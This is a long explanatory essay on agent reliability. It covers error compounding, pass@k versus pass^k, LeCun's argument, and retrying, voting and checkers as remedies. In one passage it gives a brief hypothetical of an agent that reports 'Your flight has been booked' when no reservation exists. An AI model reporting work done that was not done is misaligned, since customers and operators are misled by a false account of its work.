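# Can a language model that is right three quarters of the time solve problems on its own?

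## What "right three quarters of the time" can mean

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Companies also use them to power agents, which are systems that search the web, edit code, query databases or issue refunds, often over dozens of steps, to reach a goal someone has set. On demanding tasks, success rates between a half and three quarters are common, and an agent that completes a task once may fail at it the next time. Two agents with the same success rate can fail in completely different ways, so the rate alone isn't enough to decide whether an agent should work unsupervised.

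### How a model arrives at an answer

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce the next token, the model scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, which usually has tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A standard formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities. A separate routine, the decoder, then picks a token and adds it to the text, and the model repeats the calculation.

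Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example in which a customer asks for a refund and the model has only four possible continuations. Looking up the order scores 2.5, escalating the case 1.35, asking a clarifying question 1.0, and denying the request −1.0. The softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives probabilities of 63.7%, 20.2%, 14.2% and 1.9%, in that order. A decoder that always takes the most likely token would look up the order every time. A sampling decoder instead picks at random according to these probabilities, so more than a third of runs do something other than look up the order, and about one in fifty denies the refund.

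The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is, because the software divides the scores by the temperature before applying the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of the order lookup rises to 86.9%, and at 2.0 it falls to 45.3%. Some randomness is useful because always taking the top token can make text repetitive.

A model often gives different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, which should make them identical. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes sending one open model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and getting 80 different texts. All of them agreed for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's date of birth, and then 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City". The texts differed because the load on the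 server varied. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds up numbers. The chip rounds as it goes, so a different order gives a slightly different sum, which is enough to change which of two nearly tied tokens the model picks. With routines that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were the same.

*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured the effect of these numerical variations at temperatures above zero, across several models and chips. The effect was negligible for tokens with probabilities near 0 or 1 and significant for those between 0.2 and 0.8, so the output varies mostly where more than one continuation was already plausible.

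### From single answers to chains of steps

In a chat, a different token often changes only the wording. The consequences are larger in an agent, which is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model writes some output, the surrounding software carries it out as an action (a database query, say), and the result goes back into the model's input for the next round. Hydari and Iqbal give the example of a query that selects customers whose status is "active" and one that selects "active" or "pending". The two queries differ by a few tokens, but every later step of the analysis is based on different data.

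An agent's success rate, or accuracy, is the share of whole tasks it completes correctly, while its step accuracy is the probability that it gets a single step within a task right. Benchmark scores for agents are normally success rates. Suppose a task takes ten steps, any wrong step ruins it, and errors are independent. An agent with a 75% success rate must then have a step accuracy of about 97.2%, since 0.972 to the tenth power is roughly 0.75. This is only an illustration, because real agents sometimes repair their own mistakes, but a 75% success rate on ten-step tasks is respectable even though 75% would be a dismal step accuracy.

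A success rate also depends on what counts as success. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of an agent that finishes with the message "Your flight has been booked". The agent has succeeded only if a reservation exists in the airline's database. If there is no reservation and neither the agent nor anybody else flags the problem, the result is a silent error that the customer discovers at the airport.

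A checker can be anything that accepts or rejects an answer, such as a proof checker, a suite of software tests, another language model or a person. According to Anthropic, checks written as code are fast and cheap but can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form; a model is more flexible, but its verdicts vary from run to run; and human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive.

An agent is autonomous, as the term is used here, when its output takes effect without a person approving it first. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, contrast coding assistants, whose suggestions a programmer reviews, with customer-service chatbots, whose output is the final action. At a 25% error rate, the programmer loses time, while the chatbot's errors go straight to customers.

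### Two agents that both score 75%

Researchers have two standard ways of scoring repeated attempts. The older one, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds. Chen, Tworek and colleagues adopted it from earlier work on code generation to test Codex, OpenAI's early programming model, in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021). It suits programming because a developer can run the tests on a hundred candidate programs and keep one that passes.

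A company that handles the same request thousands of times, such as the return of a water bottle, needs to get it right every time. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates customer-service tasks in which one language model plays the customer and another has to follow the shop's or airline's rules. For this setting, the paper introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the probability that all *k* attempts at a task succeed.

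Two imaginary agents are given the same 100 tasks. The fixed agent always solves the same 75 and always fails the other 25. The random agent has a 0.75 chance of solving each task, independently on every attempt. If each agent goes through the list once, the fixed agent will score 75% and the random agent will probably score close to 75%.

With three attempts per task, nothing changes for the fixed agent. The random agent has a 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25, or about 1.6%, chance of failing all three, so it has a 98.4% chance of succeeding at least once. Its chance of succeeding all three times is 0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75, or about 42%.

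| Agent | Success rate | pass@3 | pass^3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Random | 75% | 98.4% | 42% | 10% |

Retrying therefore helps the random agent a great deal but is useless for the fixed one, which will fail on the hundredth attempt any task it failed on the first. Even for the random agent, somebody or something has to recognise the successful attempt among the three. Chen and colleagues measured how much this matters, using a version of Codex that they had trained further on self-contained functions. It solved 37.7% of their problems with one attempt each, and 77.5% with 100 attempts when the tests were available to pick out a working program. When they instead picked from the 100 the program to which the model gave the highest average probability per token, the figure was 44.5%, so most of the gain from retrying depended on the tests.

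A checker also helps the fixed agent, even though retries don't. After three rejections, the operator knows the agent has failed and can hand the problem to a person, whereas without a checker the error would have gone unnoticed.

The advantage of the fixed agent is that an operator can learn where it fails. If its 25 failures all involve, say, orders paid for with two different cards, the operator can send those orders to a human and let the agent handle the rest alone, without errors. The operator can't do this with the random agent, because its failures have nothing in common. But this only works if the operator can recognise in advance the tasks that the fixed agent will fail. Otherwise, a new task has a 75% chance of success with either agent.

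An agent can also be consistent without being competent. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) found that an agent that does nothing scores 38% on the airline tasks in τ-bench. In some of these tasks, the customer asks for a refund on a non-refundable ticket, so the correct final state of the database is the one it started in. The agent passes the same tasks on every attempt, so it scores 38% on both pass@k and pass^k for any *k*.

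Which measure to report depends on who has to deal with a failed attempt. In a blog post, Brooker (2026) calls pass@k "exponentially forgiving" because even a poor agent usually looks good at some fairly small *k*. People who use agents mostly expect them to work on each try. Brooker makes an exception for simple tasks with a reliable checker and no human waiting for the answer, where a few more attempts greatly improve the results.

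### Real agents are a mixture

Estimating these quantities for a real agent requires running it on the same task several times. Suppose an agent succeeds in six runs out of eight. Of the 56 possible sets of three runs, 20 contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for that task is 20/56, or 36%. Only two runs failed, so every set of three contains at least one success, and the estimate of pass@3 is 100%. Averaging these estimates over many tasks gives the benchmark score.

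The calculation is done for each task first, and the results are then averaged. Applying the random agent's formula to the average success rate instead can give a very wrong answer, and the size of the discrepancy shows how far an agent is from being purely random.

For example, Chen and colleagues found that Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt each and 70.2% with 100 attempts each. If every attempt at every problem had had the same 28.8% chance of success, 100 attempts would have solved practically all of them. But the chances varied enormously from problem to problem. The three problems printed as examples had single-attempt success rates of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. At a rate of 0.005, all 100 attempts fail about 61% of the time.

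The τ-bench results support the same conclusion. The best agent that Yao and colleagues tested, which used OpenAI's GPT-4o, succeeded at 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8, the chance of succeeding at a task in all eight of eight attempts, was a little under 25%. If the agent had always succeeded at the same 61% of tasks and always failed at the rest, its pass^8 would also have been 61%. If it had instead had a 61% chance of success on every attempt at every task, its pass^8 would have been about 2%. GPT-4o was in between, with some tasks that it got right consistently and many others that it got right only sometimes. The model is now old and its score is out of date, but other models show the same pattern.

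*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by the research organisation METR, reports how long a task takes humans when an AI agent succeeds at a given rate, such as 50%. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, the 50% length was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and sometimes succeeded at the rest.

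If we assume for simplicity that the agent has an even chance on each task in the uncertain third, its success rate is 50%, its pass@3 is 62.5% and its pass^3 is 37.5%. An agent with a 50% chance on every task would have the same success rate, but a pass@3 of 87.5% and a pass^3 of 12.5%. The first agent therefore gains much less from retries but is much more dependable on repeated work.

Some of the tasks in the "always" third may carry a real risk of failure that a few runs could not reveal. METR describes its usual procedure as six runs per task, and an agent with a 90% chance of succeeding at a task will get through six runs without a failure 53% of the time. This gap in the evidence is significant if an agent will do the same job ten thousand times.

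People who agree on this arithmetic still disagree about whether an agent with a 75% success rate should work alone. Some argue that errors compound, so an agent that does tolerably well on short tasks will almost certainly fail on long ones. Others think the raw error rate hardly matters when a good checker can reject wrong answers and let the agent try again. Optimists reply that error rates are falling so quickly that today's figure will soon be out of date. Rabanser and colleagues hold that average accuracy is the wrong measure because it doesn't measure whether an agent's failures are consistent, predictable and limited in the harm they do.

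## The case that errors compound and three quarters is far too little

If a language model can't recover from mistakes, its chance of finishing a task correctly shrinks with each step, and an error rate that looks tolerable for one step becomes hopeless over a hundred. The best-known advocate of this view is Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years at Meta. At a debate at New York University in March 2023, he showed a slide titled "Auto-regressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model predicts each token from the tokens before it, including those it produced itself.

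### LeCun's argument

A model's possible answers to a question form a tree that branches at every token, and some of the branches lead to correct answers. LeCun assumes that each new token has a probability *e* of taking the model off those branches for good, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)^n. If *e* is one in a thousand, 90% of 100-token answers will be correct, but only 37% of 1,000-token answers and about one in 22,000 10,000-token answers.

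An unexpected token isn't necessarily an error in this sense. In the Thinking Machines experiment, for example, both birthplaces the model gave for Richard Feynman were right.

LeCun also set out the argument in a Twitter thread, which the Japanese wiki page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces. He wrote that training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem, and that a solution would require models that are fluent without being autoregressive. A year later, in the Harvard lecture *Objective-Driven AI*, LeCun (2024) called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

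LeCun argues that more training can't make *e* small enough to stop mattering in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, an interview from the same month as the lecture. People tend to ask similar questions, he says, so a company can train its model to answer perhaps 80% of them well. The rest are a long tail of unusual requests, far too many to train on, and there the model can produce nonsense. He gives the example of English questions that a model answers well until someone translates a few of the words into another language.

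But this argument is about which prompts a model will fail on, while the formula is about how long its answers are. A model that got every familiar question right and every strange one wrong would be like the fixed agent in the earlier example, and its success rate wouldn't necessarily fall as its answers got longer. A commenter on the forum post *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* draws a similar distinction, saying that a text can drift statistically away from a model's training data and still be coherent and true.

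In the interview, LeCun called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption". By September 2025, according to PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto-regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, the slide with the formula included the words "assuming independence of errors", but the verdict was the same.

### The same arithmetic for an agent's steps

The formula also applies to an agent's steps instead of tokens. An agent with step accuracy *p* gets all *n* steps right with probability p^n, provided that errors are independent, *p* never changes and the agent can't repair a mistake.

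An agent that gets 75% of steps right completes 42% of three-step tasks and 6% of ten-step tasks. Even an agent that gets 95% of steps right fails nearly two thirds of 20-step tasks.

| Step accuracy | 3 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps | Chance of success first falls below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 42% | 6% | 0.3% | practically 0 | step 3 |
| 95% | 86% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% | step 14 |
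| 99% | 97% | 90% | 82% | 37% | step 69 |
| 99.9% | 99.7% | 99% | 98% | 90% | step 693 |

The last column comes from solving the formula for H, the task length at which the success rate drops to a chosen level *s*. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) does this in its Proposition 1. Setting p^H equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives H = ln(s)/ln(p), which the paper rounds up to a whole step. For a step accuracy of 0.75 and a success rate of one half, H is 0.693/0.288, or 2.4, so the chance of success falls below a half at the third step.

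An operator who knows how many steps a job takes can solve for *p* instead. A 90% chance of getting through 100 steps requires a step accuracy of 0.9 to the power of 1/100. That is about 99.9%, or roughly one error in 950 steps, so three quarters is far too little for a job of this length.

When *p* is close to 1, the 50% length is about 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task an agent can manage, and raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies it by ten. Both LeCun's critics and his supporters can cite this relationship. Sinha and colleagues see it as a reason for optimism, because improvements that look tiny on a single step let an agent manage much longer tasks.

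### Why a 75% success rate is not a 75% step accuracy

A success rate on whole tasks already includes the effect of errors at every step. If an agent scores 75% on a benchmark of such tasks, putting 0.75 into the formula and concluding that the agent can't get past the third step counts those errors twice.

If each benchmark task takes 40 steps, a 75% success rate implies a step accuracy of about 99.3% under the formula's assumptions. The chance of success then falls below a half at step 97, rather than at step 3 as it would if each step were only 75% accurate.

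If the unit is a whole task, 0.75 can go into the formula directly. An agent that has to succeed at three such tasks in a row completes the job 42% of the time. The formula also predicts a 56% success rate on tasks twice as long as those in the benchmark, and 32% on tasks four times as long.

The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. An agent with a step accuracy of 99.3% is much better than one with 75%, but it would still fail about half of all 100-step tasks. Reaching 90% reliability on those tasks would require cutting its error rate per step by a factor of roughly seven.

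### Which assumptions the argument needs

Following LeCun's 2023 slides, Sinha and colleagues assume that errors are independent, that the error rate is constant, and that the agent never recovers from an error. They describe the result as illustrative. The claim that long tasks are hopeless depends on some of these assumptions more than others.

The argument that errors compound doesn't require the errors to be independent. The chance of an error-free run is the chance of getting the first step right, multiplied by the chance of getting the second right given that the first was right, and so on. If none of these chances is above 0.95, the chance of completing n steps without an error is at most 0.95^n.

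Independence does matter in the choice of *p*. Researchers usually measure step accuracy as an average over many tasks, and if some tasks are easier than others, the formula underestimates the success rate. Suppose an agent makes no errors on half of its tasks and has a step accuracy of 90% on the other half. Its average is 95%, for which the formula predicts a 36% success rate over 20 steps. But the agent completes all the easy tasks and 12% of the hard ones, or 56% overall.

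The error rate doesn't have to be constant either, but it does have to stay above some minimum. Suppose an agent's error rate at each step is 25% divided by the step number. It would complete 45% of ten-step tasks and 26% of 100-step tasks, while an agent with a constant 25% error rate would complete almost none of the 100-step tasks. The rate can also rise during a task, as Sinha and colleagues found in several models.

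The argument depends on the assumption that errors are permanent. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) contrasts LeCun's model with one in which a system moves between being on track and off track. If the system has some chance of getting back on track at each step, a mistake no longer determines whether it succeeds.

### How much difference recovery makes

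LeCun's Harvard slide cites *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which tested OpenAI's models of the time on long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem with lists of numbers. GPT-4 correctly multiplied two three-digit numbers 59% of the time, and its accuracy fell to almost zero as the numbers grew longer. After the researchers trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, it was nearly perfect on problems of the sizes it had been trained on but failed on larger ones.

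These models are long out of date, but the experiments also show how the errors arose. Dziri and colleagues compared each line of a model's working with the correct calculation. The models usually got single operations right, and their wrong values came more often from an earlier mistake than from a new one, as happens when errors compound.

In their tests of four-digit by two-digit multiplication, though, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the working. Dziri and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised the answers. Even so, an error in the visible steps clearly didn't always lead to a wrong answer.

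They then prove two results about any system that makes mistakes in calculations. Proposition 4.1 is about calculations with separate parts. For example, one can multiply a number by a 20-digit number by multiplying it by each of the 20 digits and adding up the results. If each of the n parts goes wrong independently with probability ε, and the adding up is perfect, the chance of a correct answer is at most (1 − ε)^n plus a small allowance for wrong parts that happen to give the right total. This is LeCun's formula with a minor correction, and it relies on the errors being independent.

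Proposition 4.2 allows for recovery from errors. The system applies the same operation repeatedly, each time to its previous result. At each step, a correct result becomes wrong with probability ε, and a wrong one becomes correct with probability at most *c*. If one result is correct with probability s, the next is correct with probability at most (1 − ε)s + c(1 − s). Over many steps, this upper bound approaches c/(c + ε).

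A system that makes an error in 5% of steps and never recovers has a 0.6% chance of being correct after 100 steps. If it recovers from 1% of its errors at each step, the chance can be as high as 17%, and if it recovers from 20%, as high as 80%. With 20% recovery, the upper limit is also 80% after 1,000 steps, so the extra steps make almost no difference.

Dziri and colleagues are nevertheless pessimistic because they expect *c* to be tiny. In a multiplication, a system that continues from a wrong intermediate result will reach the right one only by luck. If the operation has 100 possible results and errors are spread evenly among them, *c* is about a hundredth of ε and the success rate ends up at 1% or less.

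That seems right for a model that works through a sum without checking its earlier steps, but wrong for a coding agent that runs its program, reads the error message and fixes the faulty line, since such an agent doesn't depend on luck. The proposition holds for both, but the value of *c* differs and has to be measured. Dziri and colleagues themselves recommend methods that let a model refine its output.

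Some mistakes are permanent even if the agent notices them. It can't unsend an email, for example. LeCun's formula still applies to these errors, with *e* as the chance of an irreversible mistake at each step. If 5% of steps go wrong but only one error in fifty is irreversible, *e* is 0.1%, and the agent can complete at most 90% of 100-step tasks, compared with 0.6% if every error were permanent. Over 1,000 steps, the limit drops to 37%.

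In an April 2026 talk, LeCun said that almost none of today's agentic systems can predict the outcome of their actions, which makes them bad at choosing what to do (Brown University, 2026). An agent that can't predict what an action will do will have trouble avoiding irreversible mistakes. LeCun's new company, AMI, is building "world models", which are meant to learn how the physical world behaves. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that LeCun still considers language models useful and good with sequences of symbols, but not a route to real intelligence.

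### Limits on computation

*Hallucination Stations* (Sikka and Sikka, 2025) also concludes that agents can't be trusted with complex work, but it argues from computing time, not error rates. To produce a token, a standard language model compares the tokens in its input with one another, so the work grows roughly with the square of the input's length, no matter how hard the question is. Sikka and Sikka measured a small Llama model that performs 109,243,372,873 arithmetic operations on any prompt of 17 tokens. LeCun makes the same complaint in the Fridman interview, that a model uses as much computation per token on an easy question as on an impossible one.

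Some tasks need more work than this. In their theorem, Sikka and Sikka claim that a model "will unavoidably hallucinate" when its prompt contains a task whose computing time grows at least as fast as the cube of the task's size *n*, where *n* is smaller than the number of tokens in the prompt. They base the proof on a 1965 theorem by Hartmanis and Stearns, which established that computers given more time can solve some problems they otherwise couldn't.

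They apply the same reasoning to checkers, which would rule out the obvious solution of having a second model check the first one's answers. Their example is a salesperson who has to visit 20 cities by the shortest route. To confirm by brute force that a proposed route is the shortest, a checker has to compare it with about 60 quadrillion others. A second language model has no more computing power per token than the first, so it can't do this either.

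The argument is weak because the theorem limits the work behind a single token. A model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning performs the calculation 10,000 times, and can use earlier results in later steps. Sikka and Sikka reply that the basic operation stays the same and that the number of tokens available is far too small for many complex tasks. This is fair for tasks that grow exponentially, but ordinary computers and people can't handle those either. For a task like multiplying two large matrices, which they also use as an example, an agent can write a short program and run it.

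The claim about checkers is also too broad, because many answers are easier to check than to find. Checking that a route is under 500 kilometres only takes addition, even though checking that it's the shortest may be very hard. Matrix multiplication is also a counterexample to the general rule. Freivalds' algorithm, a standard method from the 1970s, multiplies both the proposed answer and the original matrices by a random list of numbers and compares the results. The work grows with the square of the matrix size, and each round catches a wrong answer at least half the time, so a few dozen rounds give near certainty.

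The theorem also doesn't establish how often a model will be wrong. Sikka and Sikka count even a correct answer as a hallucination if the model didn't properly carry out the computation. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli prove in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024) that every language model must fail on some problems, but they acknowledge that their result doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational abilities. Companies mostly want to use agents on those problems. A proof that failures exist is compatible with failures that almost never occur in practice, a distinction that *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) draws in its title.

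Sikka and Sikka restrict their conclusion to individual models. They write that several models working together can "obviously" do more, and they mention systems that combine a language model with more rigorous methods, such as Google's AlphaGeometry2, which solves olympiad geometry problems.

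## The case that checking turns unreliable answers into reliable ones

LeCun's formula describes an agent whose errors stay in the work and spoil every later step. But if some part of the system rejects a wrong answer before the next step builds on it, the model can try again. The reliability of the whole system is then what matters, and the model's success rate mostly determines how many attempts the work takes. The strongest form of the claim is that engineers can build a system as reliable as they like from a model that is right three quarters of the time.

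Turning unreliable answers into reliable ones requires a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a wrong answer. The checker doesn't have to accept every right answer, because a false rejection only means another attempt.

### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

The mathematician John von Neumann gave the classic version of this argument in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, lectures from 1952 that were published in 1956. He started from the same problem as LeCun. If a memory circuit has a 0.5% chance of flipping its stored value in each cycle, the value has a 68% chance of being right after 100 cycles and about a 50% chance after 1,000.

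His first remedy was to run three copies of a machine and take the majority of their outputs. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, at least two of the three are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. If each copy is wrong 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. The circuit that takes the majority can also fail. If it errs 1% of the time, the combined error rate is about 3.7%. More rounds of voting can lower this only to just over 1%, because the last circuit can always fail.

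The method works only if the majority circuit is wrong less than one time in six. Above that rate, repeated voting makes the output closer to random. The method also becomes impractical for long calculations, because the construction that von Neumann could prove correct triples the number of parts with each additional step. A calculation of 160 steps needs about 2 × 10^76 parts.

His second method, multiplexing, removes the floor on the error rate. Every signal travels on a bundle of parallel lines, and the machine reads it as a "yes" if at least 93% of the lines are active and a "no" if at most 7% are. Extra circuits keep pushing each bundle back towards all active or all inactive. With parts that fail 0.5% of the time, a bundle of 1,000 lines malfunctions in 2.7% of operations, and a bundle of 10,000 in fewer than one in a billion. Von Neumann estimated that a computer with 2,500 vacuum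 tubes would need about 14,000 copies of everything to run for eight hours between errors. That was impractical, but 25% more copies would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable.

A language model that is wrong a quarter of the time exceeds the one-in-six limit, so it couldn't serve as the majority circuit. But ordinary software can count the votes instead, and it almost never miscounts. With a perfect counter, the limit rises to one half, so a model that is right three quarters of the time is good enough.

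Von Neumann assumed that every part fails independently and with the same constant probability, which he called "an unrealistic assumption". Most of the arithmetic that follows relies on the same assumption.

### Retrying until a checker accepts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *k* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. At a success rate of 75%, five attempts all fail about once in a thousand tasks, so the system gets 99.9% of tasks right. A model with a 50% success rate needs ten attempts to do equally well, and one with a 10% success rate needs 66.

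The effect is larger on long tasks. An agent that gets each step right 75% of the time has practically no chance of completing 100 steps without an error. If a sound checker examines every step and the agent may try each one up to eight times, the chance that all eight attempts at a step fail is 0.25^8, or about one in 66,000. The chance of completing all 100 steps is then about 99.8%.

Retrying failed steps requires few extra attempts. Three quarters of the steps succeed at the first attempt, and most of the others at the second. The average is 1/p, or 1.33 attempts per step, so the 100-step chain takes about 133 attempts. Longer chains need only a slightly higher limit on attempts per step. With a limit of 15, the agent would complete a million-step chain 99.9% of the time, still averaging 1.33 attempts per step.

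Checking after each step takes far fewer attempts than checking only at the end. If the same agent had to finish all 100 steps before its work was checked, it would need about three trillion attempts on average to produce one correct chain. The agent must also be able to retry each step, so the check must come before an action takes effect.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts improved the results of the models of the time. Among other tests, they used SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real bug reports that a model has to fix by editing the software. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% with 250, surpassing the 43% that the best system then available fixed with a single attempt.

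Still, 56% is much less than the formula predicts. If every bug had had the same 15.9% chance, five attempts would have been enough to fix 58% of them. As with Codex, the chance of success must have varied greatly from problem to problem. Brown and colleagues found that the share of problems solved kept rising as the number of attempts grew about 10,000-fold. In programming and formal proofs, software can verify the answers, so these gains carried over to the final results.

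### Voting without a checker

When no checker is available, the system can ask the model several times and take the most common answer. Suppose a question has only two possible answers and the model is right 75% of the time. With three votes, the majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are. Each case has a probability of 0.42, so the majority is right 84% of the time. This rises to 90% with five votes and 97% with eleven.

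Majority voting makes a wrong answer more likely when the model is more often wrong than right. On a question that the model gets right 40% of the time, a majority of eleven votes is right only 25% of the time.

| Attempts or votes | Sound checker, model right 75% | Majority vote, model right 75% | Sound checker, model right 40% | Majority vote, model right 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 40% | 40% |
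| 3 | 98.4% | 84% | 78% | 35% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90% | 92% | 32% |
| 11 | over 99.99% | 97% | 99.6% | 25% |

Voting needs the right answer to be more common than any single wrong one, so when there are more than two possible answers, the right one can win with less than half of the votes. If 40% of the votes are right and the rest are spread evenly over six different mistakes, the right answer will usually get the most votes.

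A model that is right 75% of the time on average can still be wrong more often than right on many questions. Suppose three quarters of a set of two-answer questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and the rest are hard, with a 30% chance. The average is 75%, but a majority vote over eleven answers raises it only to 77%, because the losses on the hard questions nearly cancel the gains on the easy ones. Eleven attempts with a sound checker would raise it to 99.5%. Anyone who wants to replace a checker with voting therefore has to know how accurate the model is on each kind of question, not just on average.

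### A million steps without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to complete a task of 1,048,575 steps without a mistake. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks of different sizes from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each added disk doubles the length of the solution, and the experiment used 20. According to Meyerson and colleagues, the best models working alone manage five or six disks before their success rate plummets to zero.

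Their system, MAKER, makes a fresh call to a language model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a standard procedure for solving the puzzle. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model answers with one move and the resulting position, which goes into the next prompt. Because the prompt leaves out the long history of earlier moves, that history can't confuse the model.

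MAKER collects answers for a move until one of them is *k* votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p and only one wrong answer is possible, the right answer wins with probability p^k/(p^k + (1 − p)^k), because each extra vote of required lead multiplies its odds by p/(1 − p). At a step accuracy of 75%, the odds that a single answer is right are three to one. Requiring a lead of three votes raises them to 27 to one, a probability of 96.4%. This takes between five and six votes on average, about half as many as a majority vote with a fixed eleven answers, which is about as accurate.

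Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. It got roughly one move in a thousand wrong. At exactly that rate, a system that accepted every first answer would have no realistic chance of getting through a million moves. A system that required the winning answer to lead by two votes would succeed about 35% of the time, and one that required a lead of three would succeed about 99.9% of the time. The researchers aimed for at least 95% and calculated that they needed a lead of three. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the same formula, even a model that got 75% of steps right would reach the 95% target with a lead of 16, using about 32 votes per move.

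With at least three answers per move, the run took more than three million calls to the model. The number of undecided moves fell quickly after the third round of votes, so later rounds added almost nothing to the cost. The choice of model affected the cost more. OpenAI's o3-mini made fewer errors per move than GPT-4.1 mini, but Meyerson and colleagues estimated that GPT-4.1 mini would cost thousands of dollars less than the other proprietary models they considered.

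Voting still needs many more answers than retrying with a checker. On the earlier chain of 100 steps at 75% accuracy, requiring a lead of ten votes gives the same 99.8% chance of success as retrying with a sound checker, but it takes about 20 answers per step instead of 1.33.

The arithmetic also assumes that errors are independent, but they weren't entirely. In a preliminary test, two runs over the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves had no errors in common, but in the full experiment some moves attracted repeated mistakes. MAKER reduced the problem by discarding answers longer than 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, apparently because the model's reasoning had become muddled and repetitive.

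Move 10,241 needed 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top. Some answers mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one and put disk 13 on a peg where disk 2 was on top. These answers disagreed about where disk 13 ended up in the list, so MAKER counted them as two candidates. The right answer won, but it was lucky that the votes for the same illegal move were split.

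### How far the result generalises

A short conventional program solves the Towers of Hanoi instantly. Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge this and say they wanted to measure whether models can follow instructions over a very long task, not whether they can work out what to do. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post by Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes the experiment as "flawless execution of a known plan". The experiment refutes the claim that errors must accumulate over a million steps, but it doesn't establish that a model could have divided a less familiar task into steps this small and easy.

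In a smaller, preliminary experiment, Meyerson and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 mini break the problem down. The agents voted on how to split a multiplication into simpler ones, on the answers to the parts, and on how to combine them. With enough votes, the system correctly multiplied all the tested pairs of five-digit numbers and 95% of the pairs of six-digit numbers.

The method can easily fail on another puzzle with a known procedure, Checkers Jumping, in which the player makes two rows of coloured pieces swap places by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the solution procedure, as in the Hanoi experiment, and had them make one move per call. With 11 pieces on each side, a solution takes 143 moves. OpenAI's o4-mini completed it 14% of the time without voting and 76% of the time when an answer needed a lead of three votes. With voting, it succeeded only 16%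 of the time with 12 pieces on each side and never with 13, although the 13-piece solution takes just 195 moves.

Almost every move was easy for the model, but on a few it was wrong more than half of the time, and it tended to make the same mistake. On those moves, adding votes only makes the wrong answer more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 solved the puzzle every time with 14 pieces, never with 15, and 96% of the time with 16, which makes it especially clear that length wasn't the problem.

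Pushkin and Abbé got past these moves by giving the model more context. When the votes on a move disagree, their system asks the model for eight more moves from both the current position and the previous one, and counts what those continuations imply for the disputed move. A mistake can lead to a contradiction a few moves later, giving the model a chance to correct it. With this method, o4-mini solved the 13-piece puzzle 76% of the time and GPT-5.2 solved the 15-piece puzzle every time. Different models also had trouble with different moves, so a mixed group might do better than many copies of one model.

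*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) proves that errors in a network of agents can shrink almost to nothing, assuming "sound local certification", which means that a check never confirms a false claim. The paper describes MAKER as resembling such a network only in structure, because MAKER's votes are repeated random samples. The guarantee is much stronger where a real checker exists, as it does in mathematics.

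### Proofs that a computer can check

In the programming language Lean, a mathematical proof is a piece of code, and a program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the rules of logic. If a language model writes a thousand faulty proofs of a theorem, the kernel rejects them all.

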